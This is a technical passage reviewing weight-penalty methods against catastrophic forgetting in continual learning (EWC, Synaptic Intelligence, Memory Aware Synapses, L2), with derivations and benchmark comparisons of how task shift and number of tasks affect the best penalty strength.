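Dividing by the squared distance converts a fall in loss into a curvature. If the loss has curvature h and training moves the weight a distance D to the minimum, the loss falls by ½hD². Dividing by D² leaves ½h, so with c = 1 the penalty reproduces the old loss. Zenke and colleagues say that c usually has to be smaller than 1 in practice because noisy gradients inflate ωₖ.

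*Memory Aware Synapses* (2017) bases importance on the network's output and does not use the loss. The importance of weight i is

Ωᵢ = average over inputs x of |∂‖f(x)‖² / ∂θᵢ|,

where ‖f(x)‖² is the squared length of the output vector. The formula contains no labels. A user can therefore apply it to any trained network and any unlabeled data, as *Continual Learning in Neural Networks* (2019) points out, including a chosen subset of inputs whose behavior matters most.

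### What the importance measures share

The importance formulas in Synaptic Intelligence and Memory Aware Synapses have very different motivations, but Benzing (2020) found in *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning* that both approximate the square root of the Fisher information.

Synaptic Intelligence's importance scores are close to the square root of the Fisher information because of a bias in how they are calculated. The gradient estimated from a small batch of examples is the true gradient g plus noise σ. The method uses the same batch to compute the weight's step and to measure the gradient, so it multiplies (g + σ) by itself, and the noise adds σ² on average. Benzing found that this bias is five to six times larger than the quantity the method is supposed to measure. The optimizer Adam divides each step by the square root of a running average of squared gradients,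 which turns the sum of squares into something close to the square root of the Fisher information.

Benzing compared three versions of the method to test which part accounts for its performance. The comparison used ten permuted-MNIST tasks, each of which scrambles the pixels differently, and six tasks from the CIFAR image sets. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Importance measure | Permuted MNIST | CIFAR |
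|---|---|---|
| Synaptic Intelligence | 97.2 | 74.4 |
| Same, bias removed | 96.3 | 72.5 |
| Same, bias only | 97.2 | 75.1 |
| Memory Aware Synapses | 97.3 | 73.7 |
| Square root of Fisher | 97.1 | 73.5 |
| Fisher (EWC) | 97.1 | 73.1 |

Keeping only the bias in Synaptic Intelligence works as well as the full method, and removing the bias makes the method worse. Larger batches have less noise, so under this explanation they should also hurt Synaptic Intelligence. With batches of 2,048 examples, its accuracy on CIFAR did fall, to 70.0%, while a version that measures the squared gradients directly stayed at 74.4%.

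Benzing knows of no clear theoretical reason to prefer the square root. Taking it makes the penalty more even, since a weight with 100 times the Fisher information of another gets only 10 times the protection. The resulting penalty is closer to a plain L2 penalty than EWC is.

### Starting from the behavior to preserve

*Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (Wiest, 2026) derives the penalty from a choice about what training on B should leave unchanged. In this framework, called CLOC, the designer picks a quantity q for each old example and minimizes the loss on B while keeping q at its old value. Enforcing this exactly would require the old data at every step, so CLOC instead penalizes the squared change in q and approximates that change by gᵀ(θ − θ_A), where g is the gradient of q at the old weights. Averaging over old examples gives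 a quadratic penalty whose matrix is the average of ggᵀ.

If q is the loss on each old example, this matrix is the empirical Fisher. The common form of EWC can therefore be justified as a way to preserve the loss on each old example, without any claim about curvature. The derivation also shows that EWC barely protects the examples the model has learned best, because an example's contribution to the matrix shrinks in proportion to ε² when the model gives the correct label a probability of 1 − ε. Later training can still damage the model's predictions on these examples.

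Wiest's fix, improved EWC, preserves the model's outputs instead, but ignores output changes that leave the loss the same. In practice, it divides each example's contribution by the sum of a small damping term and the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the output. In the logistic example, the contributions without damping become x², or 0.25, 1 and 9, so the input x = 3 now counts most. With Wiest's damping term, 1% of the median squared gradient, the contribution of x = 3 drops from 9 to 0.37, because damping again suppresses examples that the model fits almost perfectly.

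Improved EWC is also less sensitive to wrong labels than the empirical Fisher. Wiest trained a small classifier on 512 points and flipped 5% of the labels. The flipped examples accounted for 78% of the total importance under the empirical Fisher and 5% under improved EWC.

The cleanest accuracy test used ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, cartoons and other unusual pictures of 200 kinds of object. Wiest chose λ on validation data and compared the methods on ten different orderings of the classes. Improved EWC was 2.00 percentage points more accurate than EWC (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 3.07). On sequences of three language tasks, the two methods performed about equally.

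A broader comparison reported the best configuration for each of five kinds of task. The largest gain was in image segmentation, where the score (the overlap between predicted and true regions, at most 1) was 0.09 both with no penalty and with EWC, and 0.47 with improved EWC. In forecasting and image generation, the basic version of improved EWC brought no gain. Like EWC, it summarizes each old task in a single matrix, calculated once at the old weights, so it can miss sensitivity that affects only some inputs.

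### Different strengths for different layers

A diagonal matrix can also misstate the importance of a whole layer. Suppose two layers have two weights each, with curvature matrices [1 0; 0 1] and [1 1; 1 1]. The diagonals are identical, so EWC penalizes the same change equally in both layers. But if both weights in a layer change by the same amount, the loss rises twice as much in the second layer as in the first.

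*Layers Matter* (Moser, Anwar and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this point. If layers do not interact, forgetting is at most ½ Σ s_ℓ‖Δ_ℓ‖², where Δ_ℓ is the change in layer ℓ's weights and s_ℓ is the layer's curvature in its steepest direction. Layers whose curvature matrices have the same average diagonal entry can differ in s_ℓ by a factor as large as the number of weights. In six image networks pretrained on ImageNet, s_ℓ was 22 to 195 times as large in the most sensitive layer as in the least sensitive, and the early layers were usually the most sensitive. The paper recommends protecting early layers strongly and letting deeper ones change.

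This seems to contradict Lubana and colleagues, who blamed EWC's weakness on too little protection for deep layers. Moser and colleagues' own experiments partly explain the disagreement. They trained a six-layer network from scratch on ten CIFAR-100 tasks and divided EWC's strength by a factor α from each layer to the next. Average accuracy was 57.2% with ordinary EWC (α = 1) and 59.8% with α = 2, which protects early layers more. But forgetting was lowest when α was 1 or less, so the extra accuracy came from learning new tasks better. The forgetting results are consistent with Lubana and colleagues' explanation.

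The gain is also not very certain, since it rests on three runs per setting, with standard deviations of 1.3 and 1.5 points, and the two ranges overlap slightly. The effect was marginal in a smaller network and absent in a ResNet-18. Setting each layer's strength in proportion to its measured s_ℓ, as the theory prescribes, did worse than the simple α rule.

Moser and colleagues also applied the idea to SLCA, a method that protects a pretrained network with lower learning rates rather than a weight penalty. Final accuracy rose from 91.35% to 91.80% on a vision transformer pretrained with labels. On the same network pretrained without labels, it changed from 84.44% to 84.26%, which is within the noise.

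### Weighted penalties against plain L2

Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a small network on three permuted-MNIST tasks in sequence to make the original case for weighting parameters by importance. Without a penalty, the network forgot the first task. With an L2 penalty anchored at the old weights, it retained much of the first task but could not learn the second properly. With EWC, it retained the first task and learned the second. The paper reports this comparison only as training curves for one short sequence.

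Hsu, Liu and colleagues ran a much fuller comparison a year later in *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios* (2018). They tuned the strength of each penalty by grid search, averaged ten runs, and used permuted MNIST (ten tasks) and split MNIST (five pairs of digits). The table shows the final average accuracy in per cent. The replay buffer held 1,100 images for split MNIST and 4,000 for permuted MNIST, to match the memory that the weighted penalties use.

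| | Split, domain-incremental | Split, class-incremental | Permuted, domain-incremental | Permuted, class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty (Adam) | 55.2 | 19.7 | 74.1 | 14.0 |
| L2 penalty | 66.0 | 22.5 | 91.1 | 13.9 |
| EWC | 58.9 | 19.8 | 91.0 | 26.3 |
| Synaptic Intelligence | 64.8 | 19.7 | 93.9 | 58.5 |
| Memory Aware Synapses | 68.6 | 19.5 | 94.1 | 50.8 |
| Replay | 95.2 | 90.8 | 95.2 | 96.3 |

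L2 and EWC tied on permuted MNIST in the domain-incremental setting, although Kirkpatrick and colleagues had found a clear difference on this kind of test. Weighting parameters by importance clearly helped only in the class-incremental version of permuted MNIST, where the model must distinguish 100 classes. When the network had outputs for all 100 classes from the start, EWC scored 92.0% and L2 scored 43.2%.

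Hsu and colleagues also found that the weighted penalties depend heavily on tuning. On a sequence of 78 two-class tasks, a convolutional network trained with a running version of EWC reached 79.6% at the best λ and 54.6% at the worst, compared with 60.7% with no penalty. These MNIST results are now mainly of historical interest, because the networks were small and started from random weights.

As described in the previous section, Lubana and colleagues found that plain L2 beat EWC on harder images. As a control, they also gave each weight a random importance between 0 and 1. The table shows average accuracy on Oxford-Flowers after one pass and after thirty passes through each task's data.

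| Importance | One pass | Thirty passes |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 37.9 | 49.9 |
| Fisher (EWC) | 41.3 | 54.1 |
| Synaptic Intelligence | 36.2 | 51.1 |
| Memory Aware Synapses | 57.5 | 60.5 |
| Equal (L2) | 59.5 | 60.3 |
| Random | 58.5 | 60.9 |

Random importance values worked about as well as any of the calculated ones. Memory Aware Synapses, whose values are more uniform, performed close to plain L2, while Synaptic Intelligence did as badly as EWC. Benzing's analysis may also explain the Synaptic Intelligence result, because Lubana and colleagues trained with ordinary gradient descent, which lacks the division that gives Synaptic Intelligence its square root under Adam.

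#### Pretrained networks

Most of these comparisons started from random weights or from a network trained on a modest related data set. In *A Closer Look at Rehearsal-Free Continual Learning* (2023), Smith, Tian and colleagues tested the effect of first training the network on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They then trained an 18-layer network on ten CIFAR-100 tasks in the class-incremental setting without replay. EWC alone reached 7.7% accuracy, no better than no protection, so they combined each penalty with distillation, which trains the network to keep giving the old model's predictions on the new images. They measured forgetting as the average drop in accuracy on a task when the model knows which task it is.

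| | From scratch: accuracy | From scratch: forgetting | Pretrained: accuracy | Pretrained: forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 25.2 | 27.2 | 26.6 | 34.3 |
| Distillation and EWC | 22.7 | 7.8 | 31.1 | 12.2 |
| Distillation and L2 | 21.6 | 15.4 | 35.6 | 15.0 |

When the network was trained from scratch, both penalties reduced forgetting but lowered accuracy, because they kept it from learning new tasks. When it was pretrained, both raised accuracy, and L2 gave higher accuracy than EWC despite slightly more forgetting. The pretrained network's features were already useful for the new tasks, so it could learn them with smaller weight changes, and holding the weights in place interfered less with learning. The penalties didn't prevent more forgetting in the pretrained network than in the one trained from scratch.

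The gap was larger on ImageNet-R, with a pretrained vision transformer in which only some of the attention weights could change. Over ten tasks of 20 classes, L2 reached 76.1%, EWC 64.7%, training without a penalty 48.9%, and joint training 77.1%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of weighting, because the L2 penalty held parameters near their pretrained values from the first task, whereas EWC started only with the second. EWC needs data from an earlier task to compute importance. Smith and colleagues attribute L2's advantage to its protection of the pretrained weights during the first task.

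Even after pretraining, EWC doesn't always add much. In Moser and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-100 with a vision transformer pretrained with labels, sequential training reached 88.9% with no penalty and 89.3% with EWC. Neither their main experiments nor Wiest's include a plain L2 penalty, so the newest refinements of EWC haven't been compared with the baseline that outperformed EWC in 2023.

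## How shift size changes the benefit: two tasks

Whether a penalty helps more after a larger shift depends on whether the forgetting it prevents grows faster than the intransigence it adds. For a single weight and two quadratic losses, both grow at the same rate.

### One weight

Suppose task A's loss is h₁(w − a)²/2 and task B's loss is h₂(w − b)²/2. A's loss is lowest at a and B's at b, so the shift size is Δ = b − a, and h₁ and h₂ are the two curvatures. After learning A, the weight sits at a, and training on B adds the penalty λ(w − a)²/2. By the formula for L2 penalties above, the weight settles at

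w = a + Δ · h₂/(h₂ + λ).

The weight's new position determines both kinds of failure:

- **Forgetting** (A's loss): ½h₁Δ² · h₂²/(h₂ + λ)²
- **Intransigence** (B's loss): ½h₂Δ² · λ²/(h₂ + λ)²

Both contain the factor Δ², so their sum is Δ² times an expression in which Δ does not appear. The best λ therefore cannot depend on the shift size. The derivative of the sum with respect to λ is

Δ²h₂²(λ − h₁)/(h₂ + λ)³,

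which is negative when λ is below h₁ and positive when it is above. The summed loss is lowest at λ = h₁, whatever Δ is. This makes sense, because with λ = h₁ the penalty is identical to A's loss, and training on B becomes joint training.

Without a penalty the summed loss is h₁Δ²/2. With λ = h₁ it is h₁h₂Δ²/(2(h₁ + h₂)). The difference is the gain from the penalty:

gain = h₁²Δ²/(2(h₁ + h₂)).

The gain grows with the square of the shift, but as a share of the damage it is always h₁/(h₁ + h₂). With h₁ = h₂ = 1, this gives:

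| Shift Δ | Summed loss, no penalty | Summed loss, λ = 1 | Gain | Share of damage repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 50% |

So whether the penalty helps more after a larger shift depends on whether we measure the amount of loss it removes or the fraction. The table is only an illustration, because real losses are not quadratic over long distances. Also, once a model's accuracy on task A is near chance, a larger shift cannot lower it much further.

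A badly chosen λ also does more harm when the shift is larger. If h₂ is greater than h₁, any λ above 2h₁h₂/(h₂ − h₁) gives a higher summed loss than no penalty. With h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 4, that limit is 2.7, and λ = 10 raises the summed loss from 0.5 to 1.06 at Δ = 1 and from 8 to 17 at Δ = 4.

Noise in B's data changes the picture for small shifts. Suppose B's training data put the minimum at b plus a random error with variance v, while the true losses stay as before. Repeating the calculation for the expected loss gives a best λ of

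h₁ + (h₁ + h₂)v/Δ².

If the shift is small compared with the noise, B's data mostly push the weight in a random direction, and a strong penalty is best. As the shift grows, the best λ falls towards h₁. With both curvatures and v equal to 1, the best λ is 3 at Δ = 1, 1.5 at Δ = 2 and 1.13 at Δ = 4. Over the same shifts, the share of damage that the penalty repairs falls from 75% to 60% to 53%, although the absolute gain rises.

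### Several weights and one λ

With many weights, the best λ for each direction is A's curvature in that direction. An L2 penalty uses the same λ in every direction, so it cannot match curvatures that differ, and the best single λ depends on the size of the shift.

This example has two weights. The first has curvature 1 in both tasks and a shift of 1. The second has curvature 0.001 in task A, so it hardly matters there, and 0.01 in task B. The table gives the summed loss as the second weight's shift increases and the first's stays at 1.

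| Shift in the second weight | No penalty | Best L2 penalty | One λ per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 (λ ≈ 1) | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.37 (λ ≈ 1) | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.54 (λ ≈ 0.001) | 0.30 |

At a shift of 1, the L2 penalty protects the first weight and blocks changes to the second, which does almost no harm. At a shift of 10, blocking changes to the second weight does more harm than protecting the first one prevents. The best λ falls to nearly zero, and the penalty repairs 1% of the damage. A penalty with a separate λ for each weight still repairs 46%.

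Zhao and colleagues prove a result of this kind for noisy regression. In their example A has curvature 1 in one direction and a small value ε in the other, and B has the reverse. Even a well-tuned single λ can then do worse than a matrix of penalty strengths by an unbounded factor. They also derive the best strength for each direction j. For two tasks with n₁ and n₂ examples it is

λⱼ = (σ²/eⱼ + γⱼn₁)/n₂,

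where σ² is the noise variance, γⱼ is A's curvature per example, and eⱼ is the square of the true weight in that direction. The main term, γⱼn₁, is A's total curvature, so this is the rule λ = h₁ again. Dividing by n₂ only reflects the way they scale the loss. The extra term keeps the model from fitting noise in directions where A had little data.

### Input shift and overlap

In the one-weight model, the two tasks have different best weights. Under input shift, one set of weights can solve both tasks, but forgetting still occurs because task B's data determine the weights only in some directions.

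Evron and colleagues study this case for linear models with more weights than examples and no noise. Suppose each task has one input of length 1, and the angle between the two inputs is θ. After training on A, the model fits A exactly, so its remaining error e (its weights minus the shared solution) is perpendicular to A's input. Let e have length 1 and lie in the plane of the two inputs. Its component along B's input is then sin θ. Training on B removes this component by moving the weights a distance sin θ along B's input. That direction overlaps with A's input by cos θ, so the prediction on A changes by sin θ cos θ, and A's loss rises to

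½ sin²θ cos²θ.

This is the rule from the first section, which peaks at 45°. For tasks with many inputs, Evron and colleagues compare the two input subspaces using their principal angles, which describe how the subspaces lie relative to each other. They prove that training on B causes no forgetting, whatever the labels, exactly when every principal angle is 0° or 90°.

Evron and colleagues train without a penalty. Adding an L2 penalty turns their problem back into the one-weight model, because training on B can only move the weights along one line. The distance to cover is Δ = sin θ, and the curvatures along the line are h₂ = 1 for B and h₁ = cos²θ for A. A larger angle therefore lengthens the move and makes A less sensitive to movement in that direction.

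| Angle | Best λ (cos²θ) | Forgetting, no penalty | Gain from the best L2 penalty | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 0.93 | 0.031 | 0.015 | 48% |
| 30° | 0.75 | 0.094 | 0.040 | 43% |
| 45° | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.042 | 33% |
| 60° | 0.25 | 0.094 | 0.019 | 20% |
| 75° | 0.07 | 0.031 | 0.002 | 6% |

For this kind of shift, the benefit of the penalty peaks at about 38°, slightly before forgetting does, and then almost disappears. The fraction of forgetting that the penalty removes falls continuously as the shift grows. Without the penalty, the model forgets the same amount at 15° and 75°, but the penalty removes about half of that forgetting at 15° and about a sixteenth at 75°.

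Forgetting peaks at 45° only for a single pass through the two tasks. If training alternates between them for k stages in total, Evron and colleagues show that the worst possible forgetting is ½(cos²θ)^(k−1)(1 − cos²θ). After ten stages, this is greatest at about 18°, where it is 0.019, compared with 0.0005 at 45°. Each pass moves the weights much closer to the shared solution when the tasks are very different, but barely moves them when the tasks are nearly identical.

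#### The size of the model

Goldfarb and colleagues make the second task by randomly rotating a share α of the first task's input dimensions, so a larger α means a larger shift. They derive the worst-case expected forgetting for a linear model with p weights whose first task spans d input directions. If p is far larger than d, this forgetting is α²(1 − α)², which is greatest at α = 0.5. If p equals d, it is 2α, which rises steadily with α.

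Their general formula also covers the cases in between. The values below were computed from it for large p and scaled so that a model with all weights at zero has a loss of 1.

| Weights per input direction (p/d) | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

Even with ten weights per input direction, the largest shift is the worst. The drop at the largest shifts appears only in much larger models.

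The random rotation explains the apparent conflict with the 45° result. A randomly rotated input ends up about 45° from where it started, on average, in two dimensions, but almost exactly perpendicular in thousands of dimensions. A complete rotation is therefore an intermediate shift for a small model and a harmless one for a very large model. This fits Goldfarb and colleagues' results on permuted digits, where the peak faded in their narrower networks.

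There is little forgetting for a weight penalty to prevent when rotation has made the two tasks' inputs perpendicular, but much more in a small model, where the tasks still overlap after a large rotation.

Forgetting can also rise steadily when task similarity is measured in other ways. Cao and colleagues fixed the first task and varied how many classes in the last task were absent from the first, with four other tasks in between. Forgetting rose with the number of new classes. Their theoretical upper bound on forgetting also rises, but forgetting itself could still peak and then fall below that bound. New classes also change the labels the model has to produce, so this experiment does not test input shift alone.

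### When B has little data in a direction that A uses

Li and colleagues add noise, and this makes a penalty useful for a different reason. Their two regression tasks share the same true weights and have n examples each, with noise variance σ². The analysis treats the inputs as fixed and assumes that the two tasks' curvature matrices have the same principal directions, so each direction can be handled separately. Let h₁ and h₂ now be the curvatures per example. In a direction that task A has some data on, the expected values are exactly

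- **Forgetting:** (σ²/n) · h₂(h₁ − h₂ − 2λ)/(h₂ + λ)²
- **Intransigence:** (σ²/n) · [1 + h₂(h₂ + λ²/h₁)/(h₂ + λ)²]

The 1 in the second formula is the error that noise in A's data caused before training on B. When λ exceeds (h₁ − h₂)/2, forgetting is negative, meaning that training on B improves the model on A, because B's data carry information about the same weights.

Without a penalty, forgetting is (σ²/n)(h₁/h₂ − 1), where the ratio h₁/h₂ measures how dissimilar the tasks are. If B has as much data in a direction as A had, forgetting is zero. If n = 1,000, σ² = 1 and B's curvature is a thousandth of A's, forgetting is about 1, as large as the noise variance. B's few weak signals in that direction are mostly noise, so an unpenalized model replaces A's good estimate with a bad one.

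The sum of the two formulas is lowest at λ = h₁, as in the one-weight model, where it equals σ²/n per direction, the same as joint training. The penalty again removes a share h₁/(h₁ + h₂) of the excess loss. But here a larger shift means a smaller h₂, so the share grows with the shift, from half when the curvatures are equal to nearly all when B has almost no data in that direction.

#### An example where L2 works and one where it fails

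In one of Li and colleagues' examples, task A has curvature 1 in the first direction and 0 in the second, while task B has curvature 1/n in the first and n^(−2/3) in the second. A few further directions have curvature 1 in both tasks. Without a penalty, the excess loss does not shrink as n grows. With λ = n^(−2/3), it shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/3). For n = 1,000, λ is 0.01, and the formulas give an excess loss in the first direction of 0.009, compared with 1 without the penalty. The penalty also slows learning in the second direction, which adds about 0.002 to the excess loss.

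In the other example, A's curvatures are 1 and n^(−2), and both of B's are 1/n. Joint training solves this problem easily. For n = 1,000, the formulas give the following excess losses:

| Penalty | First direction | Second direction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.001 | 1.00 |
| L2, λ = 0.001 (the best) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| L2, λ = 1 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| λ = A's curvature in each direction | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

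No single λ suits both weights. A small λ lets B's noise overwrite the first weight. A large λ protects the first weight but also preserves A's estimate of the second, which is very poor because A had almost no data for it.

Li and colleagues describe these tasks as extremely dissimilar, but the gap between A and B in the first direction is the same in both examples. The L2 penalty fails in the second example because A's estimates vary so much in quality. The published version of their paper includes a sufficient condition for L2 to work that is consistent with this, since it depends on A's curvatures but not B's. The sum of A's curvatures must not be too large, and that sum times the sum of their inverses must be small compared with n². In the failing example the product is about n², so the condition narrowly fails.

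The failure also comes partly from training on A without any penalty. A mild penalty towards zero during task A would have kept the second weight small. The true weights have a length of at most 1, so a second weight near zero would have raised the error on B by only about 0.001.

Li and colleagues also ran simulations with 200 weights. In task A, each weight has half the curvature of the one before it. Task B has the same curvatures, but with part of their order reversed. The researchers tuned the L2 penalty for each problem.

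- **First 5 reversed:** A's curvature is at most 16 times B's in any direction. Training without a penalty did about as well as joint training, apart from a constant factor.
- **First 15 reversed:** The largest ratio is 16,384. Training without a penalty failed, and the L2 penalty kept pace with joint training.
- **First 15 and next 15 reversed:** Both fell far behind joint training.

The L2 penalty therefore makes almost no difference in the first problem, is decisive in the second, and is not enough in the third. There, A's estimates are extremely noisy in some directions of the second block, where B has far better data, so a λ that protects the first block also keeps B's data from correcting the second.

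Li and colleagues conjectured that a penalty using A's curvature would solve such cases. Li, Wu and Braverman later confirmed this in *Memory-Statistics Tradeoff in Continual Learning with Structural Regularization* for two regression tasks with random inputs. The penalty matches joint training if its strength equals A's curvature in every direction where that curvature is at least 1/n and is zero in all other directions. Storing these directions takes memory. If the penalty can store only k directions, there are tasks with k + 1 perpendicular directions on which the loss is large whichever k it stores.

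### New inputs or new outputs

The results so far treat a change in the inputs and a change in the best weights separately. Hiratani varies both in one linear model. One random matrix turns a few hidden random numbers into each example's inputs, and another turns the same numbers into its targets. Both matrices change for the second task. The correlation between the old and new input matrices is the feature similarity ρₐ, and the correlation between the old and new target matrices is the readout similarity ρ_b.

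If there are far more inputs than hidden numbers, the model's retention of task A after training on B, with no penalty, is

1 − ρₐ²(ρₐ² − 2ρₐρ_b + 1).

A retention of 1 means that the model has forgotten nothing. At 0 it is no better on A than an untrained model, and below 0 it is worse. Two worked values show how lopsided the formula is:

- **Familiar inputs, mostly new outputs** (ρₐ = 0.9, ρ_b = 0.3): 1 − 0.81 × 1.27 = −0.03
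- **Mostly new inputs, familiar outputs** (ρₐ = 0.3, ρ_b = 0.9): 1 − 0.09 × 0.55 = 0.95

Swapping the two similarities turns almost no forgetting into a complete loss of task A. Knowledge transfer, the head start that A gives on B, also changes, from −0.27 in the first case to 0.45 in the second. If the outputs don't change (ρ_b = 1), retention is 1 − ρₐ²(1 − ρₐ)², which is lowest at intermediate similarity. Goldfarb and colleagues found the same curve for very large models.

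A more recent experiment in *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning* (2026) supports the asymmetry. A student network learned from a teacher network whose weights drifted, and the student forgot more when only the teacher's output layer drifted than when the teacher's earlier layers did.

#### What an L2 penalty adds

Hiratani's model also shows how the two similarities affect a penalty. If the model learns A without a penalty and then B with an L2 penalty, the summed error on both tasks, in the limit Hiratani uses, has the form of the one-weight model, with h₁ = ρₐ², h₂ = 1 and Δ² = 1 − 2ρₐρ_b + ρₐ². A change in the outputs only increases Δ, which increases the gain but doesn't change the best λ or the share repaired. A change in the inputs reduces h₁, which reduces the share repaired.

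| | New outputs (0.9, 0.3) | New inputs (0.3, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Summed error, no penalty | 1.03 | 0.050 |
| Summed error, best L2 penalty | 0.57 | 0.045 |
| Share repaired | 45% | 8% |

So an L2 penalty is most useful when task B requires new outputs for familiar inputs. Even then, more than half of the damage remains, because the penalty slows the learning of task B as much as it protects task A.

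L2 does worse in Hiratani's own analysis, which applies the same penalty while the model learns task A. A strong penalty then hurts retention too, because the model never learns A properly. The best possible retention is 0.50 in the new-outputs case and 0.99 in the new-inputs case, but the latter requires a much weaker penalty. Using the strength that suits new outputs would reduce the 0.99 to 0.80. A user who does not know in advance how the next task will differ cannot choose a strength that suits both.

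#### The full Fisher penalty

In Hiratani's linear model, a penalty based on the full Fisher information matrix is proportional to the squared change in the model's outputs on task A's inputs, so weight changes that don't change those outputs are not penalized.

With this penalty, the loss of retention is only of the order of

N_s/(N_x(1 − ρₐ²)),

where N_s is the number of hidden numbers and N_x the number of inputs. Neither the readout similarity nor the penalty strength appears in this expression. With 10 hidden numbers, 1,000 inputs and ρₐ = 0.9, it is about 0.05, for any change in the outputs. A's inputs occupy only 10 directions out of 1,000. Unless B's inputs lie in the same 10, there is room to learn B in the remaining directions. The guarantee fails as ρₐ approaches 1, since no weights can give two different outputs for the same input. The penalty also does not reduce knowledge transfer,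 provided the model learned A with a penalty that left A's own input directions free.

In this model, the diagonal version used in elastic weight consolidation loses the advantage. The full matrix puts no penalty on the 990 directions that A doesn't use, but its diagonal penalizes every weight. Because the inputs are random mixtures, the diagonal entries are roughly equal, so the result is close to a plain L2 penalty. Hiratani found that the diagonal and L2 penalties were both much less robust than the full matrix to changes in task similarity and to the choice of penalty strength.

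#### The test on permuted digits

Hiratani then tested these predictions in a nonlinear network with one hidden layer, trained on a modified version of permuted MNIST. The network had to output a random mixture of the four binary digits that encode each numeral (9 is 1001, for example). Permuting more pixels reduced feature similarity, and changing the mixture reduced readout similarity.

Without a penalty, the results matched the theory. When the images stayed the same and the outputs changed, both retention and transfer fell below zero. When all the pixels changed and the outputs stayed the same, retention was high and transfer was zero. The dip in retention at intermediate feature similarity also appeared, but it disappeared after long training.

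Hiratani replaced the full Fisher matrix with an approximation that keeps the interactions between weights within each layer. This layer-wise version retained task A better than plain L2 for every kind of task similarity tested and over a wide range of penalty strengths. The diagonal version did far better than the linear theory predicts. Its results were closer to the layer-wise version's than to plain L2's, and slightly better than the layer-wise version's where both did poorly. Hiratani's explanation is that only some hidden units respond to any given image, so many diagonal entries are close to zero, which leaves the corresponding weights free to change.

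## Choosing the penalty strength over many tasks

With two tasks, the best λ matches the curvature of the first task's loss. Over a long sequence, the anchor moves after every task and each move adds some error, so the best λ also depends on the number of tasks. *Optimal L2 Regularization in High-dimensional Continual Linear Regression* (Karpel, Moroshko and colleagues, 2026) derives this dependence exactly for a simple model.

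### Many tasks around a common mean

Each of T regression tasks has n examples and d input features, with n no larger than d, so no single task determines all the weights. The ratio n/d is α. The features are random and independent with variance v_x, and the labels contain noise with variance v_z. The results are exact in the limit of large n and d.

Each task has its own true weights w\*_t, drawn at random from a distribution with mean w\* and covariance matrix Σ. The trace Tr(Σ) measures the shift size, which is the average squared distance between a task's true weights and w\*. The inputs follow the same distribution in every task, so the shift is a pure target shift.

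The model starts with all weights at zero. On task t it minimizes

‖X_t w − y_t‖² + λd‖w − w_{t−1}‖²,

an L2 penalty anchored at the previous task's weights. The factor d means that this λ equals the λ of the earlier ridge formula divided by the number of weights. The loss is the squared distance between the final weights and a task's true weights, averaged over all T tasks, so it counts forgetting and intransigence together.

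Karpel and colleagues give an exact expression for this loss at any λ. When λ and T are both large, it reduces to approximately

Tr(Σ) + [v_z + v_x(1 + α)Tr(Σ)] / (2λ) + ‖w\*‖² · e^(−2αv_xT/λ).

The parts have different origins:

- **Label noise** contributes v_z/(2λ). Each task pushes the weights in a partly random direction, and a stronger penalty averages these pushes over more tasks.
- **Variation between tasks** contributes Tr(Σ), which no single set of weights can avoid, plus v_x(1 + α)Tr(Σ)/(2λ). The second piece arises because the final weights lean towards the most recent tasks instead of sitting at the mean.
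- **Starting error** is what remains of the distance from zero to w\*. Each task closes a fraction of about αv_x/λ of that distance, so a strong penalty needs many tasks to close it.

A larger λ shrinks the first two parts and increases the third. Setting the derivative to zero gives the paper's main result:

λ\* ≈ 2v_xαT / ln( 4αT‖w\*‖²v_x / (v_z + v_xTr(Σ)(1 + α)) )

The numerator is proportional to T and the denominator grows only like ln T, so the best fixed λ grows like T/ln T. The product v_xα is the average curvature of one task's loss, measured on the same scale as λ. Inside the logarithm, ‖w\*‖², the strength of what the tasks have in common, is divided by terms for the two sources of noise.

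The formula is a large-T approximation. Karpel and colleagues prove that, for any ε, the true optimum is within a fraction ε of the formula's value once T exceeds a number of order 1/ε². In the examples below with T = 100, the λ that minimizes the full loss is about 10% lower than the formula's value.

### More variation calls for a stronger penalty

Tr(Σ) appears only in the denominator inside the logarithm, so more variation between tasks raises λ\*. With α = 0.6 and v_x = v_z = ‖w\*‖² = 1, the formula gives:

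| Tr(Σ) | λ\* for T = 100 | λ\* for T = 1,000 | λ\* for T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.9 | 154 | 1,190 |
| 1 | 26.5 | 176 | 1,310 |
| 4 | 34.5 | 208 | 1,480 |

At λ = 26.5, training on each task moves the weights only about 2% of the way towards that task's true weights. This apparently severe intransigence is reasonable when the tasks scatter around a common mean, because moving all the way would mostly mean learning one task's peculiarities.

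This seems to conflict with the one-weight model, where the best λ did not depend on the shift size when B's data were noise-free and fell as the shift grew when they were noisy. But a shift in that model was a lasting move to a new place. Here the lasting move is from zero to w\*, and a larger ‖w\*‖² does lower λ\*. Variation around the mean acts like extra noise. The best response to a large shift therefore depends on whether the next task is likely to shift back.

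The full loss expression also shows how much the penalty helps. The next table compares the λ\* above with fitting every task exactly without a penalty, for T = 100 and the same settings.

| Tr(Σ) | Loss, no penalty | Loss, λ\* | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 0.03 | 99% |
| 1 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 77% |
| 4 | 10.4 | 4.1 | 61% |

The penalty reduces the loss by about 3.4 at Tr(Σ) = 1 and about 6.3 at Tr(Σ) = 4. Its absolute benefit therefore grows with the variation between tasks, but its relative benefit falls because the unavoidable part of the loss also grows.

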